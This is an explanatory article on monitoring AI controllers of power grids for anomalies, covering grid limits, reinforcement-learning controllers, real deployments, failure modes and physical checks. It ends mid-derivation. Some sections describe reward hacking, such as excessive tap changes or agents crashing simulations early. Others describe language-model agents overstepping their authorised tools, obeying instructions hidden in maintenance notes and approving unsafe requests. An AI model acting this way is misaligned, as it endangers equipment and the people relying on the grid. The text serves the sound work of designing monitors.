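# Anomaly detection as a safety monitor for AI-controlled energy systems

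## AI control of the grid and the job of a monitor

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that depart from what a model of normal behaviour predicts. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find worn bearings. On an electricity network, it could serve as a safety monitor, a separate system that watches a machine-learned controller and the grid around it and raises an alarm when the controller's inputs, its commands or the grid's response look wrong. The monitor does not set equipment or optimise anything. Its usefulness depends largely on what the controller sets and how much time anyone has to stop it, both of which follow from how a grid works.

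### What a grid must keep within limits

Human dispatchers watch transmission networks day and night. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) describes their job as keeping the network within its frequency, voltage and thermal limits by sending remote commands to lines and substations.

Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission operator, describes the control room's task as keeping generation and consumption in balance at all times. When a poor weather forecast or a power station's late change of plan upsets that balance, the operator activates "control energy", extra or reduced output that suppliers hold ready.

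Voltage, unlike frequency, differs from place to place. Engineers usually state it per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% above nominal. A common target range is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. Voltage that falls too low can cause a spreading collapse, while high voltage stresses insulation and can cause equipment to disconnect automatically.

Line loading is the current through a line as a share of the most it can carry without overheating. A hot line sags towards whatever is beneath it. If the line then disconnects, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single component, a rule called N-1 security.

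The equipment and people that enforce these limits work at very different speeds. A protective relay, a device that opens a circuit breaker when a measurement crosses a set limit, typically clears a short circuit in about a tenth of a second. An inverter, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, can correct its output in a fraction of a second. A generator's governor needs seconds, and a transformer's tap changer usually waits tens of seconds to avoid reacting to brief dips. Software in the control centre sends new targets to generators every few seconds and recalculates the cheapest safe dispatch every few minutes. Human operators work over minutes and hours. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that operators in Belgium try to take less than 30 minutes to work out how to re-switch the network.

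Most of the transmission controllers that researchers test in simulators make one decision every five minutes. They would take over work from control-centre software and operators. At that pace, a monitor has time to examine a command before it reaches any equipment, but it would have almost no time to do so for a learned controller inside an inverter.

### What an AI controller can set, and how it learns

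An AI controller is a machine-learned system whose outputs determine the settings of grid equipment, directly or after an operator approves them. Most of this equipment predates AI by decades. Several of the devices below work by changing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power holds up the voltage at its location.

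| Equipment | What the controller changes | What this mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer tap changer | The ratio between the windings, in small steps | Voltage |
| Capacitor bank | Whether the bank is on and supplying reactive power | Voltage |
| Inverter | Active and reactive output | Voltage, frequency |
| Battery | The rate of charging or discharging | Frequency, line loading |
| Line and busbar switches | Which lines, generators and loads share a connection | Line loading |
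| Flexible load | When large consumers draw power, and how much | Frequency, line loading |

Much of the research on such controllers uses reinforcement learning, which ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, defines as learning by trial and error from rewards or penalties. At each step *t*, the controller receives a description of the grid's state, *s*ₜ, and picks an action, *a*ₜ. A simulator then computes the next state and a numerical reward, *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Training adjusts the controller to raise the expected sum Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. After enough repetitions, the controller picks actions that scored well. Engineers don't write the rule that maps states to actions, and the quality of the reward formula and the simulator limits how well the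 controller behaves.

### What operators ask of such a controller

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) states the task most clearly. It is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) co-written by staff of the French, German and British grid operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO. A controller has to run a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps. It receives the output of every generator, the demand at every load and the status of every line. In some tasks it can disconnect or reconnect a line, or move a component from one busbar of a substation to the other. In others it adjusts generation by rescheduling fossil-fuelled plants, curtailing wind and solar, or charging and discharging batteries.

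Switching costs almost nothing, so operators want help with it, but the number of options grows quickly. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load allows 55 different reconfigurations. In the larger test grids, a single substation can have more than 65,000. Lines also go out for maintenance, and in some tasks a simulated opponent disconnects lines at random to imitate storms.

The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

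*R* = α*R*<sub>survive</sub> + β*R*<sub>overload</sub> + η*R*<sub>cost</sub>

The survival term adds a fixed amount for every step the grid keeps running. The overload term adds the spare capacity on all lines, with negative values for overloaded lines. The cost term subtracts the cost of rescheduled generation and lost energy. An episode ends early if demand goes unserved or part of the grid splits off, and the simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps.

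Marchesini and colleagues scored several standard algorithms by survival rate, the share of the month for which the grid kept running. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations and 50 preselected switching actions, the widely used algorithm PPO reached 0.74, and 0.99 once the researchers added a rule that kept it idle while every line was below 95% of capacity. The same rule raised an older algorithm, DQN, from 0.07 to 0.86, which suggests that much of competent grid control is leaving the grid alone. On the grids with 36 and 118 substations, no tested combination did better than 0.29, or eight or nine days of the month, even at the easiest level. On the small grid, controllers that adjusted generation instead of switching reached 0.17 at best.

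The researchers also tried training for safety directly, using a version of PPO that penalises violations of operating constraints. It performed poorly even with 14 substations, and its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained versions. The researchers suspect that the constrained problem is harder to optimise.

These scores are a lower bound for the field, since Marchesini and colleagues used off-the-shelf methods and capped computing time at 48 hours. Specialised designs perform better, at least on small grids. Fabrizio and colleagues gave each of the 20 lines on a 14-substation grid its own learning agent, with another agent to choose among them. One version of their system survived 5,667 of 8,064 steps on average in validation runs, compared with 998 for a controller that did nothing. Other designs combine simulation with hand-written rules. The controller in *A Rollout-Based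 Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) has a prepared switching arrangement for each of two lines whose loss is especially dangerous. It can apply the arrangement when the line's loading is between 92% and 100% and a forward simulation shows no collapse, and it reverses the change once the loading has stayed below 88% for two steps.

All of this happened in simulators, and Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge several differences from a real grid. Their load and generation data are realistic but synthetic. Real systems may have hundreds or thousands of buses (the connection points at which engineers calculate voltage). Random line failures are a weaker test than N-1 security, which requires the grid to survive any single failure. Real operators also cannot move every component to every busbar, and they try to prevent overheating at all costs instead of waiting for a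 line to disconnect. *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control* (De Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), written for the engineering association CIGRE, reports from interviews with European operators that many promising academic methods for re-switching the grid fail in practice because they ignore such constraints.

### Advice and action in 2025 and 2026

A good score in a simulator is weaker evidence than a field trial, in which a controller runs on part of a live network under supervision, and a field trial is weaker evidence than routine service. It also matters whether the AI only advises, proposing a setting for a person to decide on, or sends the command itself.

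Software that recommends switching actions is now used in real control rooms. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, identifies GridOptions as the first such tool in use there. It helps operators plan a day ahead for congested lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* reports that GridOptions is used at TenneT, a Dutch and German grid operator, and notes that tools of this kind remain in assistance mode, with recommendations going only from the software to the operator.

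The operator's approval can include safety checks that the optimiser skips. The optimiser in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* checks its proposals with only a static analysis of the network, because a full set of checks would take too much computing. Operators are responsible for any further studies, such as those of short-circuit currents and dynamic stability, and need time to carry them out. A utility that let such a tool act without approval would lose those checks unless it automated them too.

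Other assistants are further removed from the equipment. The US research institute EPRI (2026) offers a language-model tool, aLLarMa, for free testing. It answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data. The German research organisation Fraunhofer has shown its GridCompanion running in a control-systems laboratory, and VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) stresses that the tool does not interfere with grid operations. Neither tool proposes settings for equipment, so neither is an AI controller, though a misleading answer could still lead an operator to make a wrong decision.

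The best-documented system that acts on its own is Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot. It began as a set of master's theses and then became a decision-support tool. Operators were sceptical of it and hardly used it, and at one point Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025 the company put a fully automatic version into live operation. The software forecasts how much control energy the system will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Swissgrid calls the tool AI but does not name the learning method. As a safeguard, Swissgrid says, operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. The tool's task is also fairly low-risk, since it buys balancing energy from suppliers who have already offered it and does not switch lines.

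De Oliveira and colleagues summarise operational results from a second case, an AI controller for voltage and reactive power in Japan's Nagano region. Its developers trained neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) offline, and the system recommends control settings online. It kept voltages within their target ranges with far fewer operations of capacitors, reactors and transformer taps. It is unclear from the summary whether an operator confirms each setting, so the system could be advising operators or acting on its own.

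North American operators have moved more cautiously. In September 2024, six system operators from Australia, California, Denmark, Great Britain, Ireland and Texas met to compare their uses of AI. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that most were still exploring it for operations. By August 2025, ERCOT, which manages 90% of the Texas load, was using machine learning to forecast the charge of the state's batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers up to a week ahead. The same white paper lists reinforcement learning for voltage control, frequency control and congestion only in a table of possible uses. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done, and it ranks poor data first among the problems to fix.

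Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, lists the actual operational uses of AI as drone line inspection, load forecasting, line rating and equipment health, and vegetation management. In his diagram of real-time use, an operator reviews the AI's result before anyone makes a decision. In California, CAISO's *Artificial intelligence exploring its use in grid modernization* describes a search with several vendors for suitable tools. The US Department of Energy (DOE) aims to make grid decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster under its Genesis Mission, a national research programme. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reported in July that the programme funds tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. These goals and grants do not show that any such tool has been deployed.

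None of these operators or agencies documents a reinforcement-learning controller that switches lines, moves taps or runs batteries on a live grid without human approval, or a supervised field trial of one. Utilities may run unpublished trials, but for now the evidence on how such controllers fail comes almost entirely from simulators.

### What a monitor adds

ERCOT's own work shows what an anomaly detector looks like in a simpler setting. Its staff check electricity prices for errors, most of which turn out to stem from wrong input data in the program that dispatches generators. The existing check follows fixed rules, and ERCOT admits that some problems could stay hidden for more than six months. The replacement under development combines learned models with plain statistics such as the Z-score,

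*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

where *x* is the new value, μ the average of past values and σ their standard deviation. A price with a Z-score of 5 lies five standard deviations from the average. That makes it an anomaly, and someone should look at it. It may still be correct: a heat wave can produce an extraordinary price with no error anywhere. An anomaly is a departure from a model of normal behaviour, and whether it is harmful is a separate matter.

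It is often more useful for a grid monitor to compare a measurement with a physical prediction than with a past average. Engineers call the measured value minus the predicted value a residual. Suppose a voltage meter sticks at 0.97 p.u. An AI controller that relies on it keeps raising the local voltage, and the true value climbs to 1.04 p.u. A monitor that estimates the voltage from neighbouring meters and the known properties of the lines would find a residual of −0.07 p.u. and could raise an alarm.

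The protective relay in that substation would not act, because it compares measurements at one device with fixed settings, and 1.04 p.u. is inside the normal band. It will act if the voltage crosses those settings, but by then the damage may be under way. Utilities should keep their relays whatever else they install, but a relay does not check whether the last ten commands made sense.

A network intrusion detector would also raise no alarm. It inspects data traffic to check which machines exchange messages, what format they use, and whether the pattern resembles an attack. The tap commands in the example come from the authorised controller over the authorised channel in the correct format. The only problem with them is their physical effect on the grid, which the detector does not model.

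A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. For another of his examples, Dziho trained a simple model to predict which buses of a test network were at risk of bad voltage. It raised false alarms on 2 of the 24 normal buses (8%) and missed 5 of the 21 buses at risk (24%). The data came from a single snapshot of the network, with no equipment failures and no AI controller. When a controller is present, an average miss rate is not enough to evaluate the monitor. If the controller had gone wrong at only the five missed buses, the monitor would have missed every controller failure. The evaluation therefore needs the conditional miss rate, which is the share of controller failures that the monitor misses.

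## Deciding what the monitor must catch and where it should look

A conditional miss rate counts controller failures, so someone has to define a failure before measuring it. Published research is only a partial guide. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie reviewed work mostly from 2020 onwards and found that many studies still judge AI models by accuracy or cost savings, without working out how an error would affect voltage, frequency or reserves. A utility needs to know these physical effects because the same forecasting error may be harmless on a mild afternoon but overload a power line on a hot one.

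### An example feeder

In a fictional example, a 20 kV line called a feeder carries power from a substation to a few thousand homes and businesses. Its voltages must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. (19 to 21 kV). *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) applies the same limits to a simulated feeder and takes them from ANSI C84.1, the US standard for supply voltage.

Every hour, an AI controller sets the feeder's tap changer, ten batteries and ten capacitor banks. It reads the voltage meters, the charge in each battery, the present equipment settings, and forecasts of demand, sunshine and price. The mix of equipment is realistic. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, Zhang (2026) trained a controller in simulation to run the same three types, along with diesel generators.

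The 21 settings interact. The tap changer moves the voltage of the whole feeder, a capacitor bank raises it mainly nearby, and a battery lowers it while charging and raises it while discharging. The capacitor banks alone allow 1,024 on/off combinations. Engineers therefore cannot give the monitor a list of correct commands for every hour to check the AI's commands against, so it has to rely on indirect signs that something is wrong.

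Harm on this feeder means a voltage outside the limits, an overloaded line or transformer, or equipment that wears out early.

### Four places to look

The monitor can look for those signs at four points:

- **Inputs** are everything the controller reads, including the utility's records of which equipment sits where.
- **The controller's internal state** is what it computes on the way to a decision, such as the reward it expects or a score of its own uncertainty.
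- **Commands** are the 21 settings it sends out.
- **The grid's response** is what the voltages and currents do afterwards.

The AI's inputs, internal state and commands are available before any equipment moves. With an hour between decisions, the utility can hold each set of commands for a minute while the monitor examines them, and lose almost nothing. The equipment's response comes too late to prevent the first bad command, but it is the only direct evidence of what the command did, and the monitor can use it to stop the next one.

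A utility that buys its controller from a vendor can normally see the inputs and commands, but may not see the internal state unless the contract provides for it. Measurements of the system's response depend on the accuracy of the meters, and if the monitor and controller read the same faulty meter, both can make the same error.

### Wrong data, by accident or by design

Bad measurements are the most ordinary cause of trouble. A meter sticks, or a radio link drops out and the control system keeps displaying the last value it received. In the earlier example of a stuck meter, the controller responded to the false reading as it was trained to, so its internal state would look normal. Each command would also look reasonable, although a run of commands that all raise the voltage at one spot is a clue.

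The inputs give a better warning sign. Real voltages fluctuate constantly, if only slightly, so a meter that returns the same value for hours has probably failed. If the controller corrects in small steps, the monitor has several hours to notice the failure. But a false reading of 0.90 p.u. could trigger a large correction in a single decision, and the monitor would then need to catch it before the commands go out.

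The utility's records can also be wrong, which is harder to spot because no readings freeze or jump. Xia tested several such errors separately on the simulated feeder: listing a capacitor bank as off when it was on, assigning a solar installation to the wrong one of the feeder's three phases, understating a tap position by one step, and understating the impedance (resistance to alternating current) of a side branch. Standard bad-data tests caught gross errors, such as a wrong switch position, but not these small ones. A feeder has few meters, so the software that estimates its voltages fills the gaps with rough demand forecasts. When a record is slightly wrong, the software can attribute the mismatch to errors in the forecasts.

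Deliberate tampering produces the same symptoms. Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major vendors, some of which could let an intruder take over whole fleets. An attacker who understands the feeder can choose false values that agree with one another, so the inputs may look healthier than those from a faulty meter. Zhang adds that very small, deliberate changes to a neural network's inputs can produce a wrong output.

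An intruder might instead alter the commands on their way to the equipment, or replace the controller's model file. The monitor doesn't need a statistical detector for either attack. It can compare the settings the controller sent with those each device reports receiving, and check the model file against a stored checksum. A forged command can change a voltage within seconds, so the comparison has to run continuously.

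Xia points out that malicious and accidental changes to a record look identical in the data. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm before anyone has established intent, which the security team can do later.

### Unfamiliar days and slow change

A controller can also fail when every measurement is correct. Zhang lists conditions that may be missing from a feeder controller's training, including a surge in air conditioning use during a heatwave, an unplanned public event, storm damage to solar panels and irregular cloud shading. A neural network may then confidently choose a poor action, such as supplying far too much reactive power.

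Sometimes a single input shows that the controller is outside the conditions it was trained on, as when demand is higher than any value in the training data. Often, though, each value is ordinary and only the combination is new. Suppose the controller was trained on sunny weekdays and cloudy public holidays. A sunny holiday with the factories closed brings high solar output and low demand, and the surplus pushes up the voltage at the far end of the feeder. A monitor that checks one reading at a time would find nothing. An uncertainty score might rise, if the controller produces a reliable one. The controller's commands may or may not look unusual. Harm can follow within minutes of the equipment responding, and it lasts until the controller's next decision unless somebody intervenes.

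Slow changes leave the monitor far more time to detect them but produce a much fainter signal. As cables and connectors corrode, transformer insulation degrades, and residents install heat pumps and car chargers, the simulator used to train the controller gradually stops matching the real feeder. Zhang notes that these changes shift the network's physical properties by small amounts that are often indistinguishable from random noise.

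For a single reading that is true, but an average can separate the two. Suppose the residual between measured and predicted voltage has a standard deviation of 0.005 p.u., and ageing has shifted its average by 0.001. One reading tells the monitor almost nothing, since the shift is a fifth of the ordinary scatter. Over 30 days of hourly readings, the uncertainty of the average falls to

0.005 / √720 ≈ 0.0002 p.u.

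and the shift is about five times that. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent. Real residuals follow the weather and the working week, so several months of data may be necessary. Months are usually available, however. What matters is that the monitor compares new residuals with those from when the controller entered service. If it compares them only with last month's, the drift becomes part of what it treats as normal.

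### Rewards that leave something out

A reinforcement-learning controller may perform exactly as trained and still do damage because the reward omitted something the utility cares about. The usual name for this is *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as an agent obtaining reward in an effective but unintended way, often by optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. The flaw may also lie in the simulator. For example, if simulated batteries never age, the controller learns that it can charge and discharge them hard without wearing them out.

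*Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that if the reward is heavily negative at most steps, an agent may learn to crash the simulated grid early, since a short episode collects fewer penalties. A defect that crude would show up in training, but omissions from the reward that leave the grid running are more likely to reach a real feeder.

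This could easily happen with Zhang's formula, in which the reward is the negative of three costs: energy bought from the wider grid, local generation, and electrical losses. A separate penalty covers voltages outside the limits, overloaded equipment and failed power-flow calculations. Neither the reward nor the penalty accounts for moving the tap changer, switching a capacitor bank or wearing out a battery. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of uncertainty. On the example feeder, however, a controller with the same reward could move the mechanical tap changer every hour, or 8,760 times a year, to save a trivial amount of energy each time.

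The inputs would look normal, the internal state would show a high expected reward, and the voltages might be better than ever. The monitor could detect the problem only from the running total of commands, because no single tap movement is abnormal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real measures of the task separately from the training reward. For this feeder, those would include tap movements per day, capacitor switching and the number of full charging cycles for each battery. Such wear takes months or years to cause a breakdown, but other omissions from the reward leave the monitor less time. If the reward ignores the charge that the batteries should reserve for an emergency, the shortage matters as soon as someone needs that charge.

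### Language-model agents with too much reach

So far, the controller has been a trained model with 21 outputs, and it cannot issue a 22nd. An agent built on a large language model instead reads text, decides what to do and calls software tools, so what it can do depends on which tools its developers connected. *TwinGridShield* (2026) gives examples of tasks one might perform on a power system, such as querying the control centre's main software, summarising alarms, drafting a change in generator output or preparing a switching request. *GridMind*, a project of Argonne National Laboratory in the US, uses such agents to coordinate the simulations that control-room staff rely on.

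Suppose the utility adds an agent to the example feeder and authorises it only to propose battery schedules. It might still request a tap change because it has a tool for that and the change would solve the problem it is working on. It might also follow an instruction hidden in a maintenance note, since language models do not reliably distinguish data from instructions. When Xia let language-model agents judge requests on the simulated feeder, they often checked the voltage estimate against independent meters without being told to. But an inserted note or a wrong phase label in the records led them to approve unsafe requests.

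An agent that exceeds its authority is easiest to catch by checking its commands. The utility can list which equipment the agent may adjust and by how much, and the monitor can treat anything else as an anomaly without a learned model of normal behaviour. Harm can follow within seconds of a tool call reaching real equipment, so earlier warnings are useful. The log of tool calls may provide one, for example if the agent looks up the tap changer's address when it has no reason to. The agent's written reasoning may also help, though it may not reflect what actually produced the action.

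An authority list would not catch the unsafe approvals in Xia's tests, because approving requests was the agents' job. To catch them, the monitor needs to check the physical effect of the action.

### Controllers that cause trouble together

A second feeder from the same substation might have its own AI controller. If both controllers read the same price forecast, they might both decide to charge their batteries at two in the morning. Voltages on each feeder could stay within limits while the substation transformer that supplies them both overloads. A monitor attached to either controller would find normal inputs, internal state and commands. Only a meter at the transformer, or a comparison of the two sets of commands, would reveal the problem.

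The best-known simulations of many AI users on one grid come from the research organisation RAND. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted an existing economic game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, companies that manage the demand of many consumers, decide how much to take. The researchers measured the performance of the whole grid as

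Φ = Σ*U* − Σ*C* − λ|*M*|

where *U* is each aggregator's benefit, *C* each generator's cost, *M* the mismatch between supply and demand, and λ a large penalty. At each step, one randomly chosen player may change its setting. It picks action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)), where *u* is the payoff and *T* controls how strongly the player favours the best option. Bad choices are therefore rare but possible.

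Tapia and colleagues tested four "AI" advantages separately, giving some players more options to choose from, more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures, or a stronger preference for the best option. They raised the number of AI players from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at each level.

Trouble arose only in the version where AI players could pick any setting, rather than only settings near their current one. With one or three AI players of each kind, the grid's score rose to nearly its maximum. With six or more of each, the score rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell into a poor state, with a score roughly 300 times as far below zero as the average final score with one AI player of each kind. A player with the full range of options would occasionally make a large, bad move, and the others could not compensate.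 Players restricted to small steps made only small mistakes.

This is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because the researchers saw the same falls when they ran the original game, in which every player has the full range of options and none has AI. The freedom to make large moves caused the falls. The model also has no voltages, overloaded lines or cascading failures, although RAND's plain-language summary describes the study as simulating "a working power grid". The score is an economic measure, so a fall in it does not represent a blackout. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game's results. They present the paper as exploratory, and it has not been through formal peer review.

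The model also doesn't quite match the two feeders charging at once, since each fall began with one player's unusually bad choice, which a monitor on that player's commands could have flagged. The simulations do support limiting how far any controller may move a setting in one step. When the researchers restricted the AI players to nearby settings and left their other advantages in place, the runs settled at a stable score. That score was well below the best the game allowed, but only about a fifth as far below zero as the poor state's score.

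### How much time there is

The grid reacts quickly even to a controller that makes decisions only once an hour. A capacitor bank changes the voltage almost as soon as it switches on, and a wrong setting then stays in place for up to an hour.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, which AI did not cause, shows how quickly a voltage problem can spread once generators begin to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the final briefing of the official expert panel convened by Europe's association of transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, chiefly ineffective control of voltage and reactive power. Some finer details in this timeline come from an earlier briefing, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

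| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | About 725 MW of solar generation trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | About 930 MW of wind and solar generation starts to trip across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
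| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |

The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, which held the voltage down. Each loss raised the voltage further and caused more plants to trip. Spanish operators had equipment that could have absorbed more, but they had to switch it in by hand, and ENTSO-E found they had no time to do so. An alarm at the first trip would have given them 19 seconds before the second. Voltages had fluctuated noticeably since 10:30, so they had two hours to act on weaker signs.

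One feeder could not black out a peninsula, and most of its failures develop more slowly than a blackout of that size. The times in the next table are rough estimates for the example feeder.

| Failure | Inputs | Internal state | Commands | Grid's response | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or stale measurements | Frozen values; meters that disagree | Normal | Plausible, but may all push one way | Departs from prediction, if a sound meter is nearby | Minutes to hours |
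| Unfamiliar conditions | Unusual values or combinations | Uncertainty may rise | Odd or ordinary | Poor voltages soon after the command | Minutes |
| Incomplete reward | Normal | High expected reward | Too many movements over time | Often normal | Hours to years |
| Slow change in the feeder | Gradual shift within the noise | Mostly normal | Mostly normal | Small residuals that lean one way | Months |
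| Tampering | May look normal | Model file may differ from the original | Sent and received settings may differ | Departs from prediction | Seconds to hours |
| Language-model agent exceeding its authority | May contain planted instructions | Unexpected tool calls | Equipment or amounts not on its list | Normal until the action takes effect | Seconds |
| Several controllers together | Normal for each | Normal for each | Normal for each, but aligned | Overload at shared equipment | Minutes to hours |

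A monitor that watched only the inputs, as many data-quality tools do, would miss an incomplete reward and a clash between controllers. Monitoring commands and the grid's response covers more of the listed failures, and a utility can observe both without the vendor's help. Some checks must finish before each set of commands leaves the control centre. Others, such as counting tap movements or averaging residuals, are informative only after weeks of records, and the utility has to assign someone to read the results even when no alarm has sounded.

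## Checks based on physical laws and operating limits

The simplest check compares one reading with a fixed range. If a voltage meter on the example feeder reads 1.60 p.u., the meter is almost certainly wrong, because equipment would have disconnected long before the voltage rose that far. The monitor can reject such a reading without a model of the feeder. More demanding checks use the laws of electricity to combine readings from several meters.

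### Ranges, rates of change and stale data

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), a guide to one of the rules for the North American transmission grid, lists four signs of poor data: a value is outside its range, is overdue for an update, was entered by hand to override a meter, or is flagged as suspect. Manual entries deserve attention on a feeder with an AI controller. An engineer might enter 1.00 p.u. for a meter under repair and forget to remove the entry, and the controller would keep treating it as a live measurement.

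A range check needs two sets of limits, one for operating the feeder and a much wider one for rejecting readings as meter faults. The operating limits on the example feeder are 0.95 and 1.05 p.u., but a reading of 1.07 is plausible, and the utility needs to know about it. If the monitor discarded everything above 1.05 as a meter fault, it would hide the overvoltages it is meant to detect.

Detecting stale data also takes two checks. When a radio link drops out, the timestamp on the displayed value stops advancing, and the monitor can raise an alarm once the timestamp is too old. A stuck meter may still send fresh timestamps, so the monitor must also look for values that stay the same for too long. The time limit depends on the meter, because one that rounds to the nearest 0.01 p.u. can report the same value for an hour while working properly.

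Both kinds of fault are easy to find in real records. *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used data from Oncor, a large Texas utility. Some of its meters reported less than 100 V for long periods, on a network where household supply is nominally 120 V. The researchers also had to discard voltage records that were flat lines.

Rate-of-change limits catch a reading that jumps while staying in range. *How SCADA Acquires and Processes Data* describes these limits in the control-room software of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which collects readings and sends commands. An engineer sets the largest acceptable change between two scans. On the example feeder, the limit has to allow for the real jump in voltage when a capacitor bank switches on. The same software uses a deadband, a margin by which a value must return inside its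 limit before the alarm clears. Without one, a voltage hovering around 1.05 p.u. would set off the alarm repeatedly.

The monitor can apply similar limits to the AI controller's commands. Xie recommends keeping learned decisions within predefined operating limits. Some limits depend on the current state of the equipment. Suppose a 1 MWh battery is 30% charged and the controller commands it to discharge at 0.5 MW for the next hour. The power is within the battery's rating, but the discharge would require 0.5 MWh and the battery holds only 0.3 MWh.

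The monitor itself can also stall or crash, and the control room then sees no alarms, just as it would if nothing were wrong. NERC's guide describes a "heartbeat" or "watchdog" program that raises an alarm when the main alarm software stops. Engineers must design the watchdog to keep running when the alarm software stalls.

### Whether a command took effect

After the controller sends a command, the monitor should check that the equipment carried it out. Oracle's *Remote SCADA Operation Warnings* describes the basic method in commercial software for utilities. A timer starts when an operator confirms a remote switching operation. If the device does not report a change of state before the timer expires, the software raises an alarm.

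A device can report that it is in the right state when it is not. T&D World's *Georgia Power Exposes Misbehaving Capacitors*, an article by a manager at the US utility, describes a trial on about 50 capacitor banks. Engineers attached an ordinary electricity meter to each bank to measure the current in its neutral wire. In a healthy three-phase bank, the phase currents are nearly equal and cancel out in the neutral. If a fuse blows or a switch fails on one phase, they no longer cancel and the neutral current rises.

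The utility installed the meters in spring, and by the end of summer about 10% of the banks had reported a problem, with no false reports. Some high-voltage switches showed as closed but were open inside, a fault that checking their reported status would have missed. The manager is not a neutral source, because his employer has filed for a patent on the device, but repair crews confirmed faults on site with handheld current probes.

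The method also could not always distinguish a healthy bank from one with all three fuses blown, which shows zero current. Some meters were too coarse to register the small neutral current of a healthy bank, so about 20% of the fixed banks that took their meter supply from existing low-voltage wiring showed zero current when everything worked.

On the example feeder, the monitor could use the voltage instead. Suppose switching on a certain bank normally raises the voltage nearby by 0.010 p.u., and each reading has a standard deviation of 0.002. The difference between a reading just before the command and one just after has a standard deviation of

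0.002 × √2 ≈ 0.0028 p.u.

If the voltage does not move, the result is about 3.5 standard deviations below the expected value. The comparison works best over a few seconds, before changes in customer demand can move the voltage on their own.

### Balancing the power at a bus

Power cannot accumulate at a bus, so the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. Suppose two lines bring 50.2 and 30.1 MW into a bus, and a meter on the outgoing side reads 79.8 MW. The mismatch is

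50.2 + 30.1 − 79.8 = 0.5 MW

Whether 0.5 MW matters depends on how accurate the meters are. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 MW and their errors are independent, the variances add, and the standard deviation of the mismatch is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 MW

The mismatch is therefore 0.58 standard deviations, well within ordinary meter error, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the meter on the larger line reads 55.2 MW instead, the mismatch grows to 5.5 MW, or 6.35 standard deviations, which random meter error would almost never produce.

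If the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, the mismatch has to exceed 2.6 MW to trigger an alarm. A meter that consistently reads 1 MW too high would usually pass, although a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, could eventually detect the error.

A balance check also can't identify which meter is faulty. The mismatch would be the same 5.5 MW if the larger line's meter were accurate and the outgoing meter read 5 MW too low. Identifying the faulty meter requires more than the minimum number of measurements.

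### State estimation

State estimation extends the balance check to a whole network. The state, *x*, is the voltage at every bus, including its angle (its timing relative to a reference bus). Once engineers know the state and the properties of the lines, they can calculate every power flow. Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022), in *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*, give the standard equation:

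*z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*

Here *z* is the list of measurements, *h* the network equations that convert a state into the readings perfect meters would give, and *e* the measurement errors. The software chooses the state that minimises

*J*(*x*) = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter *i*. Dividing by the variance gives accurate meters more influence. The network equations are nonlinear, so the software starts from a guess, solves a straight-line approximation around it, and repeats the process until the state barely changes. The result, *x̂*, is the weighted least-squares estimate, and the residuals are

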